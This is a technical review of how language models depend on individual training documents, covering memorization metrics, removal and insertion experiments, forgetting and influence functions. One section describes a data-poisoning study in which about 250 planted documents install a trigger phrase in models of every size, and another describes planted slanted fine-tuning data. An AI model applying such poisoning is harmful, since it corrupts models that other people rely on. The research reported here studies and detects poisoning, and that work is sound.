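A claim is usually the answer to a question, so it matters whether counterfactual memorization predicts how a model answers. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand records were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, one with the original answer and four with a single token of the answer replaced at random. The researchers measured influence as the reduction in the model's loss.

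Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. But when the researchers trained a model on all the records and asked it the questions, it reproduced far more of the answers that had near-duplicates. Those answers scored 0.36 on a standard measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and the unique answers scored 0.07. The answers most at risk of being reproduced would therefore have ranked near the bottom by counterfactual memorization.

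For a unique record, the largest influence of any training record was on average 9.1 times the second largest, and it normally came from the record itself. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was 1.3. In one example from Meeus and colleagues, the five largest influences came from the record and its four variants. Researchers can therefore use the same retraining data to distinguish a text that depends on one document from a text that depends on five similar ones, if they examine all the influences and not just the largest.

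A model can repeat much of a record's wording and still get the claim wrong. One record, which had four near-duplicates, said that a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean sea bass" in 1977. The model's answer repeated most of the passage, including the wholesaler's reasons for choosing the name, but called him John L. L. Smith and dated the invention to the 1960s. A unique record said that the football player Brett Favre filed his retirement papers in January 2011. The model answered that he had announced his retirement in October 2008, at the age of 39. These are only two examples, but they show that a model can get better at predicting a document by training on it and still be unable to state the fact it contains.

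Near-duplicates also make it hard to say how many documents a text appears in. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted invented 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a model of similar size on the books. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from others it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for passages that appeared once and 0.90 for passages that appeared ten times in exact copies. When they changed four tokens in each repetition, the score fell only to 0.87, and with about a third of the tokens changed it was still 0.68.

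The same study found that such variants are common. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences that the researchers collected from the Pile, a widely used training corpus, had at least one variant with four or fewer tokens replaced. A search for exact copies would miss these variants, but they still lower a document's counterfactual memorization.

### Small models and many passes

A model with 112 million weights was small even in 2021. The models also went through their data 60 times, which favored memorization because memorization grew with the number of passes. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 passes so that the models would fit the data well enough to study, and they note that developers usually make fewer passes over very large corpora.

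The long training probably also widened the gap between the two groups of models. Accuracy on the validation set began to fall after about five passes, so by the end, the models that had never seen an article were probably worse at predicting it than they had been earlier. Contextual memorization, a stricter measure described in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), addresses this problem by comparing a model's loss on a text with the lowest loss that a model reaches without training on that text. Many of the scores around 0.165 might be considerably lower by this measure.

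How the results would change for a model the size of a commercial chatbot is harder to predict, because larger models memorize more but a larger corpus is also more likely to contain other versions of the same information. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a more capable model might show strong influence between documents that share a meaning but no wording. In their own results, high textual overlap usually explained strong influence. If they are right, retraining a large model could reveal single documents behind paraphrased claims, which is evidence their experiment lacks.

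The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The original study took 1,200 training runs, and later studies have reduced the computation by using little data or few models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies the method to models that predict which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. It uses 25 random subsets, with each pair of answers in 20 of them, so the average for models trained without a given pair comes from only five runs. Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation by training a full image classifier once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, but this failed completely to detect memorized examples.

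### Estimating memorization without retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They split a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation s, and count the passage as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

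The first condition is that the model is reasonably likely to produce the continuation s after the beginning. The threshold m is 0.01 for a four-token name. The second condition is that s is much likelier after this beginning than in general, so the ratio of the two probabilities must pass a threshold n. The general probability, P(s), is estimated by averaging the probability of s after each of 5,000 random passages from the training data. For example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, not because the model remembers a particular text. The ratio would then be low. The threshold n is set separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy to predict.

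To check the ratio metric against retraining, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 passages ending in names, from "United States of America", which appeared about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which appeared once. For each passage, they trained a model without it, leaving other mentions of the name in place. The correlation between the metric and counterfactual memorization, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.71. They recommend the metric for ranking passages but not as a substitute for the counterfactual score.

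They then applied it to two families of models, LLaMA and OPT, with up to 13 billion weights. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the passages that passed the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities and countries. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occur only once in The Pile. Larger models reproduced more passages, but the proportion that met both conditions generally fell with size. If the metric is accurate, a large model's ability to reproduce a passage often doesn't depend on the one document that contains it.

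The metric is less useful for factual claims because it compares prompts, not training sets. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital city of France is" and 0.1% after a random passage. The ratio is 900, which could easily count as memorization, although no single page is responsible for the claim. A high ratio shows that the model associates the answer with the question, but not whether it learned the association from one document or from thousands.

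## Removing the documents that state a fact

Retraining on random subsets shows how much one document matters when many others are missing too. To test a particular claim, researchers can instead collect the documents that appear to state it, delete them all, and train a model on the rest. If the model no longer makes the claim, the deleted documents contain a removal set. If it still does, the remaining documents were enough to produce the claim.

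### More documents, more correct answers

Interest in this test grew partly out of a correlation between a model's accuracy on quiz questions and the number of training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents in its training corpus, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

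People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with few matching documents, so those questions were not simply harder. Counting the documents that mention only one of the two entities predicted whether a model would answer correctly less well than counting those that mention both, and it stopped being predictive when fewer than five documents mentioned both.

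Even so, the correlation doesn't show which documents a model needed. Suppose one matching document in a thousand states its fact clearly enough for a model to learn it from that document alone, and the others contribute nothing. A fact with ten matching documents would have about a 1% chance of including a clear one, while a fact with 10,000 would almost certainly have several. Accuracy would rise with the number of matching documents even though each fact depended on only a few, just as it would if every matching document contributed a little.

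Many of the matching documents didn't state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant but not the full answer.

A retraining experiment then tested the correlation. It compared a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on C4 with a second one trained without the documents that matched a sample of questions, 100 from each range of document counts. Those documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but changed little on questions with few, most of which the first model couldn't answer anyway.

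As a group, then, the deleted documents were necessary for many of the answers. Because the experiment deleted them all at once, it can't show whether an answer depended on ten documents or ten thousand. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. A third model trained without a random 30% of the corpus would have shown how much of the damage came from the shorter training.

Around the same time, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to establish causes without retraining. They drew a diagram of which quantities they assumed to affect which others, and used a standard formula to adjust for the confounders:

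P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In one hypothesis, X is the place that appears most often alongside a person's name in the corpus, and Y is whether the model names that place. Z, a confounder, is how often the person and the place appear together. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the comparisons, weighted by how common each value is.

The study covered 32 models and found evidence of three shortcuts: repeating a sentence from the training data, giving the answer that most often follows a sentence pattern, and giving the answer that most often appears with the subject. In the study's example, Chicago is the place that appears most often with Barack Obama, so a model using the third shortcut would say that he was born there. Pages about his career in Chicago would then be among the causes of a claim that none of them contains. However, the estimates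 depend on the diagram being right, and because they concern statistics of the whole corpus, they can't identify particular documents.

### Rerunning part of pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the same idea by changing one short stretch of a model's pretraining. They used the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. OLMo 2's developers have published its training data in order, so the researchers could start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and replay the same documents, replacing only the ones they had chosen.

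The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of simple statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The researchers counted a fact as learned by the end of the stretch if the model ranked the right answer first at that checkpoint, had been wrong at every earlier one, and stayed right until step 10,000 (for the smaller model) or step 30,000 (for the larger one). Within the stretch, they replaced every document that mentioned both entities in any of these facts with an unrelated document, nearly always of exactly the same length. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either entity.

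| Model | Training steps changed | Facts targeted | Documents replaced (both entities) | Documents replaced (either entity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B | 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B | 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

The researchers trained five models per condition because even exact replays of the same data gave different results. They attribute this to the way training divides the work among several processors.

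Replacing the documents that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy in all four stretches, but the models still scored 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Replacing the documents that mentioned either entity completely prevented learning in every stretch.

Two checks suggest that the losses came from the missing facts rather than general damage to the model. Accuracy on the thousands of other ParaRel facts barely changed. Replacing the documents with ones that stated the same type of fact about other entities had about the same effect as replacing them with unrelated documents, so the losses depended on the specific pair of names.

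The documents that mention both Greece and Athens therefore help a model learn the capital of Greece, but the model often still learns it when they are deleted from one stretch. Deleting every document that mentions either name does prevent the model from learning it, but for the 7B model's first stretch this meant removing 43.7% of the documents and 53.4% of the tokens. Removing a much smaller set might also have worked.

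The drastic version also removes documents that aren't evidence for the targeted facts. If one of those facts is that a certain district is in Russia, the model trains for hundreds of steps without any document that mentions Russia, and may come to give the word a lower probability in any sentence. The steady accuracy on other facts is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but doesn't rule one out for the targeted facts, which the models had only just begun to get right.

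### Questions without a pair of names

Many questions, such as "What do herpetologists study?" from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, can't be reduced to two names. For MMLU and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ, Nadkarni and colleagues used the search methods BM25 and DPR to find the documents most relevant to each question and its correct answer. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. DPR compares numerical representations of the query and the document, so it can match texts that use different words. The researchers replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question and trained three models per condition. The table gives the percentage of targeted questions that the models answered correctly.

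| Model and questions | Original documents | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

The researchers chose these questions because the original model had answered them all correctly. Yet models retrained on exactly the same documents missed between 10% and 22% of them. If an auditor deletes some documents, retrains once and finds that a claim has disappeared, training randomness could easily be the cause.

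For the 1B model, replacing the BM25 matches lowered accuracy by 13.8 points on MMLU, 18.5 on OpenBookQA and 41.5 on SciQ. Across both models, the replacement removed between 22% and 66% of the accuracy above the baseline. In exploratory experiments, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference, so the remaining accuracy probably didn't depend on the next thousand documents in the ranking.

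The differences between question sets are hard to interpret. The 1B model had 424 targeted questions from SciQ and 47 from OpenBookQA, so the SciQ experiment replaced 15.4% of the documents in the stretch, compared with 3.8% for OpenBookQA. A document deleted for one science question may also have helped with another, which could make SciQ look more dependent on each question's own matches than it was. The advantage of BM25 over DPR is hard to interpret for a similar reason. On MMLU, the two methods replaced about the same share of the 1B model's documents, but the BM25 documents were longer and accounted for 17.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.9% for DPR.

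The researchers had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matched documents for each question to see how many contained an answer. It judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of the documents had enough information to answer correctly, depending on the question set and the search method. These judgments agreed only moderately with a human's. GPT-5 accepted a careers page as answering the question about herpetologists, but the passage quoted from the page says they study "reptiles and snakes", and the correct answer is reptiles and amphibians.

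### Adding the documents earlier

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose items that the model normally learned in the next stretch and moved the matching documents from that stretch into the current one, replacing unrelated text. The model then trained on the matching documents from both stretches within a single stretch.

On ParaRel, this raised accuracy well above the majority baseline in every case, though never to 100%. The results on the other questions varied more. With BM25 matches, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ and from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU. The 1B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose only from 15.2% to 22.7%, still below the 27.6% baseline, and it fell slightly with DPR matches.

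These gains show that extra supporting text can make a model learn a fact sooner, but not that the added documents were sufficient for any claim. The models had already been trained on thousands of steps' worth of other text, some of which probably stated the same facts. Inserting a document about an invented fact avoids this problem, because no earlier document can have mentioned it.

### Why so many facts survived

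One possible reason is that the models had already learned much of what they needed before the stretch began. For the 1B model, the first stretch covered 500 of the 2,000 steps completed by its end. For the 7B model, the second covered 150 of 3,150. If matching documents are spread evenly through the data, the experiments removed between 5% and 25% of the matching documents that the models would have read by then. Removing recent documents may have a larger effect than these percentages imply, because models partly forget what they read earlier.

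The earlier documents can't have been enough by themselves, because the models got every targeted fact wrong at the start of the stretch. But the right answer may have ranked a close second, so that a little more evidence, or a general improvement in answering questions, put it first.

The drastic version of the experiment limits this explanation, because the models didn't learn the facts even though the same earlier documents were left in place and training continued for the same number of steps. Unless losing the answer words themselves caused this failure, the surviving facts must have depended on documents in the stretch that mention only one of the two entities.

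Some of those documents probably state the fact in other words. The researchers searched for exact names, so a page that calls Athens "the Greek capital" would not have matched if it never used the word "Greece". A page about a Canadian economist may never mention Canada. Such pages stayed in the corpus when the researchers deleted only the documents with both names, but the drastic version removed them. GPT-5's judgments don't help estimate how many such pages there were, because it read only documents the search had found.

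A model can also combine documents that don't state the fact, as in the example of the novelist born in Hilo, or guess the answer from the name. One ParaRel fact is that the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari, where the name contains the answer. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. The majority baseline accounts for guessing the most common answer for each type of fact, but not for guessing from names. Part of the 30.7 to 66.5 points may therefore reflect guesses from names rather than support from any particular group of documents.

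Accuracy can also understate the effect of removing documents. If the removal lowered the probability of "Athens" from 60% to 20% while every other city stayed below 10%, the model would still rank Athens first. Accuracy would not change, even though the log-probability of "Athens" would have fallen by 1.1 nats.

The remaining accuracy could come from a few clear statements that the search missed or from thousands of weak hints, so it is not evidence that support for the facts was spread across many documents. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to delete larger and larger sets of documents from all of the training data, which neither Nadkarni and colleagues nor Kandpal and colleagues did.

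### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept the documents but, before training, used a program to replace the names of people, places, organizations and similar entities with codes such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same code throughout a document, so the text still made sense, but the model could not use the codes to connect what two documents said about the same person. The program left dates and numbers unchanged.

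The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the altered version. When the models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the model trained on the original text answered 34.1% of questions correctly without any supporting text, and the model trained without names answered 2.9%. When the questions came with a text that contained the answer, the model trained without names did slightly better than the other. It could therefore find answers in a text, even though it had learned very few facts about named entities.

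The 2.9% figure calls for some caution because the standard procedure also replaces the names in the test questions. Without further information, nobody could say where PERSON74 was born. Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9% for a version of the test with the real names restored, but they describe that version only for tasks that come with supporting text, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects what the model failed to learn.

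When they replaced only half of the mentions that the program had found, accuracy was 20.9%. When they replaced three-quarters, it was 9.0%. The program had missed 10% to 13% of all mentions, which stayed in the text. If names survive independently of one another, about 30% of the sentences that mention two entities would keep both names in the first case, and about 11% in the second. The models kept 61% and 26% of their original accuracy, so accuracy fell more slowly than the number of intact statements.

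If the test measures learning fairly, the model learned many facts even without most of the sentences that stated them, as expected if their support was redundant. However, the average covers facts with very different numbers of sources. So many documents could state a famous fact that a tenth of them would be enough for the model to learn it, while it might not learn an obscure fact without its only source. Telling these cases apart would require results for each fact, along with the number of documents that stated it.

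Removing the names late in training had a much smaller effect. When Cohen and colleagues continued training the ordinary model on text without names, its accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The model kept most of what it had learned from earlier documents. This supports the suspicion that experiments that change only one short stretch of pretraining underestimate how much a claim depends on the documents that state it.

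## Inserting a document and tracking what is retained

Removal experiments start with a corpus in which nobody knows how many documents support a claim. In an insertion experiment, researchers add a known number of copies of a new passage to the training data, then test whether the model makes the passage's claim. If it does, the inserted documents were a sufficient set. If it doesn't, that number of documents was not enough for that model at that point in its training.

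The result doesn't carry over directly to claims that a corpus already supports. When many documents state the same claim, the first has by far the largest effect, and an insertion experiment measures that effect. The experiment can show that one page would be enough to teach a model a fact, but not that any particular page mattered to a model trained on hundreds of pages stating it.

### One passage in one batch

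Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, in eight groups of four. The models in a group shared a random seed, so they had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) first reached its peak. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four models in each group.

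The new row contained a 194-token passage. One model was trained on a passage stating that Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist, had joined the Beatles for recording sessions in 1962. Another was trained on a passage about Jimmie Nicol, the real drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on tour in 1964. The third was trained on random characters, and the fourth on the original row. Harrington's name appeared nowhere else in the training text, while Nicol's full name appeared four times.

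To find out what a model had learned about Harrington, the researchers compared its predictions of the Harrington passage with those of the model in the same group trained on the Nicol passage, and vice versa. The table gives the average advantage, in nats per token, of the models trained on each passage.

| Passage | Before insertion | 50 steps later | Final step | Minimum detectable effect at final step |
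|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0 | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.025 |
| Nicol (real) | 0 | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.079 |

After fifty steps, both passages still showed an advantage in all eight groups. Over 194 tokens, the advantage totaled about 7.5 nats for Harrington and 8.5 for Nicol, far too little for a model to recite the passage. Even at the end of training, the models' average loss on unseen text was about 3.2 nats per token, or 620 nats for a passage of this length.

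By the final step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. For Harrington it was 0.025, so they would probably have detected the early advantage of 0.039 if it had lasted. For Nicol it was 0.079, almost twice the early advantage, so they could easily have missed an advantage that never faded. The evidence of forgetting therefore comes mainly from the Harrington passage.

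The passage may also have had a lasting effect on a single claim. An average gain of 0.025 nats per token adds up to 4.8 nats over the passage. If all of that fell on one claim, it would be slightly more than enough to raise the claim's probability from 1% to 90%. The gain was probably not that concentrated, because counting only the 105 to 113 tokens that carried content raised the averages by just about a third. But the researchers measured the passage as a whole and didn't test who the models would name as the Beatles' pianist.

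The finding covers a single early exposure in one small model, followed by more than 9,000 updates on other text. Speck and Shepard also added the passage test after seeing the results of their planned test, which measured how much the error rises when they average the weights of two finished models. The planned test didn't distinguish the invented subject from the real one either.

The inserted row had a lasting effect on the weights. At the end of training, a model trained on it was 44% as far from its unmodified twin as two models with different seeds were from each other. However, random characters moved the weights about as far as the two biographies did, so this distance is not evidence that a model retained the text. Comparing a model's predictions with its twin's would also have been misleading, because the largest difference at the final step, 0.052 nats per token, was on a passage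 that the model had never been trained on.

### Thousands of single exposures

Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample. Banaei and colleagues re-ran a stage of OLMo 2's training and inserted 7,814 documents into it. They paired each document with another of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which of the two to insert. In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared only once. By the end of the stage, the inserted documents had gained an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than their partners, and the inserted document had gained more in 85% of pairs. This effect is slightly smaller than Speck and Shepard could reliably have detected, so the two results are compatible.

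The researchers needed the partners because documents they hadn't inserted also became more likely. Scientific papers from arXiv made up 90% of the inserted text, and held-out papers gained 0.042 nats per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023, so about two-thirds of an inserted paper's total gain was shared with papers the model wasn't trained on. Much of the shared gain may reflect familiarity with scientific prose rather than support for any particular claim, but someone could easily credit a document with an effect that came from similar documents.

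Banaei and colleagues also tracked how the gain faded, using copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their highest measured gain, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. Yet the early and late documents ended up with about the same gain, so someone who tested only the finished model would miss the forgetting. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage, so the early documents had a much larger effect at first (0.084 nats per token, compared with 0.022 for the late ones) and then lost more of it.

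The remaining traces were fairly durable, with 89% of the average effect still present after the researchers trained the model further to turn it into a chat assistant.

### Repetition, paraphrase and forgetting

Most facts that a model knows appear in its training data more than once. In 2024, Chang and colleagues studied repetition by adding 120 invented passages to the training data of partly trained OLMo models. Each passage appeared either once, ten times in identical copies, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. They tested each passage with fifteen sentences: five copied from it, five reworded, and five that required combining several of its statements.

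Each exposure raised the log-probability of the copied sentences most and of the combined statements least. The first exposure had the largest effect. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but models that had already trained on more text didn't gain more.

The researchers described forgetting with a simple formula:

change in R ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

Here R is the share of the gain that remains, t₁ and t₂ are two times after the last exposure, and a is the rate of forgetting. By this formula, a model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but models generally forgot them faster. At the middle checkpoint studied for the 7-billion-weight model, a was 0.25 for copied sentences after identical exposures and 0.21 after paraphrased ones. By step 2,000, the gains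 from copies and paraphrases were similar.

Chang and colleagues extend the line until R reaches zero and call the interval at that point a learnability threshold. They argue that if the corpus mentions a fact at longer intervals, the model loses each gain before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This could explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. It also suggests that a single page is often not enough to teach a model an ordinary fact.

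The threshold is an extrapolation, though, and the researchers expect it to vary with how many related facts the corpus contains. Later results from Banaei and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because their earliest documents still had a measurable effect after almost 20,000 further updates. But their learning rate was falling, which would have slowed the forgetting, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

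Banaei and colleagues also varied the number of copies, using arXiv papers.

| Copies of the paper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (nats per token) | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.328 | 0.726 |

Each copy added about 0.02 nats per token, with no sign of diminishing returns up to 32 copies, though this growth has to stop once a model predicts the text almost perfectly. The 32 copies together had a large effect, but no single copy accounted for much of it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern without inserting anything. As OLMo-7B trained, its recall of facts improved mainly according to how often they appeared in the corpus.

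A document's effect also depends on its exact form. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the source code of scientific papers and tested it on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers, the effect was, by a rough estimate, only a third as large.

A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about one fact as it learns others. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating statements, the model answered fewer than 10% of questions about the first fact correctly, whether it had learned that fact from repeated statements or varied examples. Teaching the later facts with varied examples preserved more of the earlier knowledge. In some cases, the model still assigned the statement of a fact a higher probability than before training, even though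 it failed every question about that fact.

A model can lose access to a fact it still stores. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports experiments in which models stopped recalling old facts after training on new ones, but recalled them again once the researchers removed a shared component from the weight changes. Other changes caused a slower and more lasting loss. An insertion experiment that tests the model only with questions could therefore miss a document's effect, while one that measures only log-probability could find an effect that doesn't change the model's answers.

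### How many documents are enough

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to change its behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, so that a rare trigger phrase would make the models produce nonsense. For each setting, they trained three models with different seeds.

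Inserting 250 documents produced the behavior in models of every size, but inserting 100 did not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest ones, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may need no more documents because they learn more from each one. Chang and colleagues observed this effect of model size for invented facts.

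Training with 100 planted documents is like starting with 250 and deleting 150, so the smallest removal set for a model trained on 250 should contain no more than 150 documents. The smallest sufficient set contains between 101 and 250. A few hundred documents were enough even in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, so a behavior doesn't necessarily depend on more documents when the corpus is larger.

The number 250 doesn't apply to factual claims in general. No other document contains the rare trigger or shows what should follow it, but if someone planted 250 pages naming Lyon as the capital of France, the model would also read a huge number of pages that mention Paris. A planted trigger also only has to produce one crude response, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to answer many different questions with it. A claim about an obscure person is more like the trigger, since few other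 pages mention the name, but the experiments don't show how many documents it would need.

Later training can weaken a planted behavior even without competing examples. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a different response in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights. The response became less reliable as the model continued training on ordinary text, and how quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the data.

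### Effects smaller than the variation between runs

The removal experiments showed that a claim can disappear by chance after retraining. Researchers therefore have to compare any change with the variation between training runs on the same data before attributing the change to a document.

Banaei and colleagues could measure this variation because OLMo 2's developers had released runs of the same training stage with different data orders. On documents that neither run had trained on, two runs differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average. But the difference had a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents, more than enough to hide an effect of 0.001 on a single document.

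The effect of insertion also varied greatly between documents, partly because inserting thousands of documents together affected their neighbors unevenly. When Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that 1% of the held-out documents would pass by mistake, just 3.8% of the documents inserted a single time passed it. The average effect was beyond doubt, but the researchers could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document.

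Averaging over more runs improves precision, but only with the square root of the number of runs. Speck and Shepard would need about 800 groups to detect effects a tenth as large as they could detect with eight. Each of their runs took 9.8 hours, so training two models per group would take almost two years on one machine, even for a very small model and a single pair of passages.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the variation part of the definition of influence. They treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce. A document's influence is then the difference between two distributions of results:

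influence = Δ(results with the document, results without it)

The results could be the probabilities that different models assign to a claim. The difference Δ can be the change in their average, the change in their variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

A document's average effect may not be enough to show its influence. In an invented example, every model trained with a certain document gives a claim a probability of 0.6. Without the document, half the models give it 0.95 and the other half 0.25. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so the document's average effect is zero. But if a model makes the claim whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, all the models make it with the document and only half make it without. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, in the version that Mlodozeniec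 and colleagues use, is 0.35. They found a real case in a simple curve-fitting problem, where removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions much more variable. Their demonstrations used small models and datasets, such as handwritten digits, so it is unclear how often this happens with language models.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. Given the result of a training run, a researcher has to decide whether the document was in the training data. The easier it is to tell, the more influential the document. They express this as a single number:

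μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α is the chance of concluding that the document was missing when it was present, β is the chance of failing to notice that it was missing, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. If the researcher accepts a false alarm rate (α) of 5%, the chance of noticing from one run that a document was missing is 26% when μ is 1 and 91% when μ is 3.

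Panda and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't always rank documents. In their example, removing one item always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but the first removal is better for someone who will retrain once, and the second for someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model. They argue that the problem disappears in practice because training consists of many similar updates, whose combined effect approaches a normal curve. This argument seems weaker for pretraining, where a document may appear in only one update out of thousands. A single μ also describes a shift between two curves of equal width, so it is poorly suited to a document that mainly reduces variation between the models.

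Panda and colleagues avoid hundreds of retraining runs by estimating μ from comparisons between training examples and the test question at many points during training. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on a set of instructions that included 50 with a negative slant on Joe Biden. More than 60% of the slanted instructions ranked in the top fifth by influence, compared with 44% for an earlier method called LESS, and the scores varied less between three training runs. The experiment shows that the method can find examples planted to push a model in one direction during fine-tuning, but not whether it could detect the effect of one ordinary web page on a claim learned in pretraining.

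## How estimated influence is spread over documents

Researchers have used influence functions to estimate how much each of millions of documents influenced a single output, without retraining the model. They can then see whether a few documents stand out or many contribute a little.

### Deriving an influence score

Training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to lower the average loss over N documents:

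J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which for a language model is minus the log-probability of the text. Its gradient, ∇L(z), lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. If training has reached the lowest point of the average loss J, the gradient of J is zero, because no small change to the weights would lower J.

Suppose that one document z now counts slightly more than before, by an amount ε. The lowest point moves to where ∇J + ε∇L(z) = 0. If the weights move by a small step Δ, ∇J changes from zero to roughly HΔ. H, called the Hessian, is a matrix that records the curvature of J, meaning how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. Solving HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0 gives the step:

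Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This step changes the loss on an output q by ∇L(q)·Δ. The log-probability of q is minus that loss, so:

change in log-probability of q ≈ ε ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Adding one more copy of z corresponds to an ε of 1/N, and removing z corresponds to an ε of −1/N. A document has a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

The inverse curvature matrix, H⁻¹, accounts for the other documents. Suppose a model has two weights, and both gradients are 1 for each weight. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the first contributes 1/10 to the score and the second contributes 10. Changing the first weight would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, so one document can barely move it but can move the second weight more easily.

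### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which ignores how weights in different layers interact.

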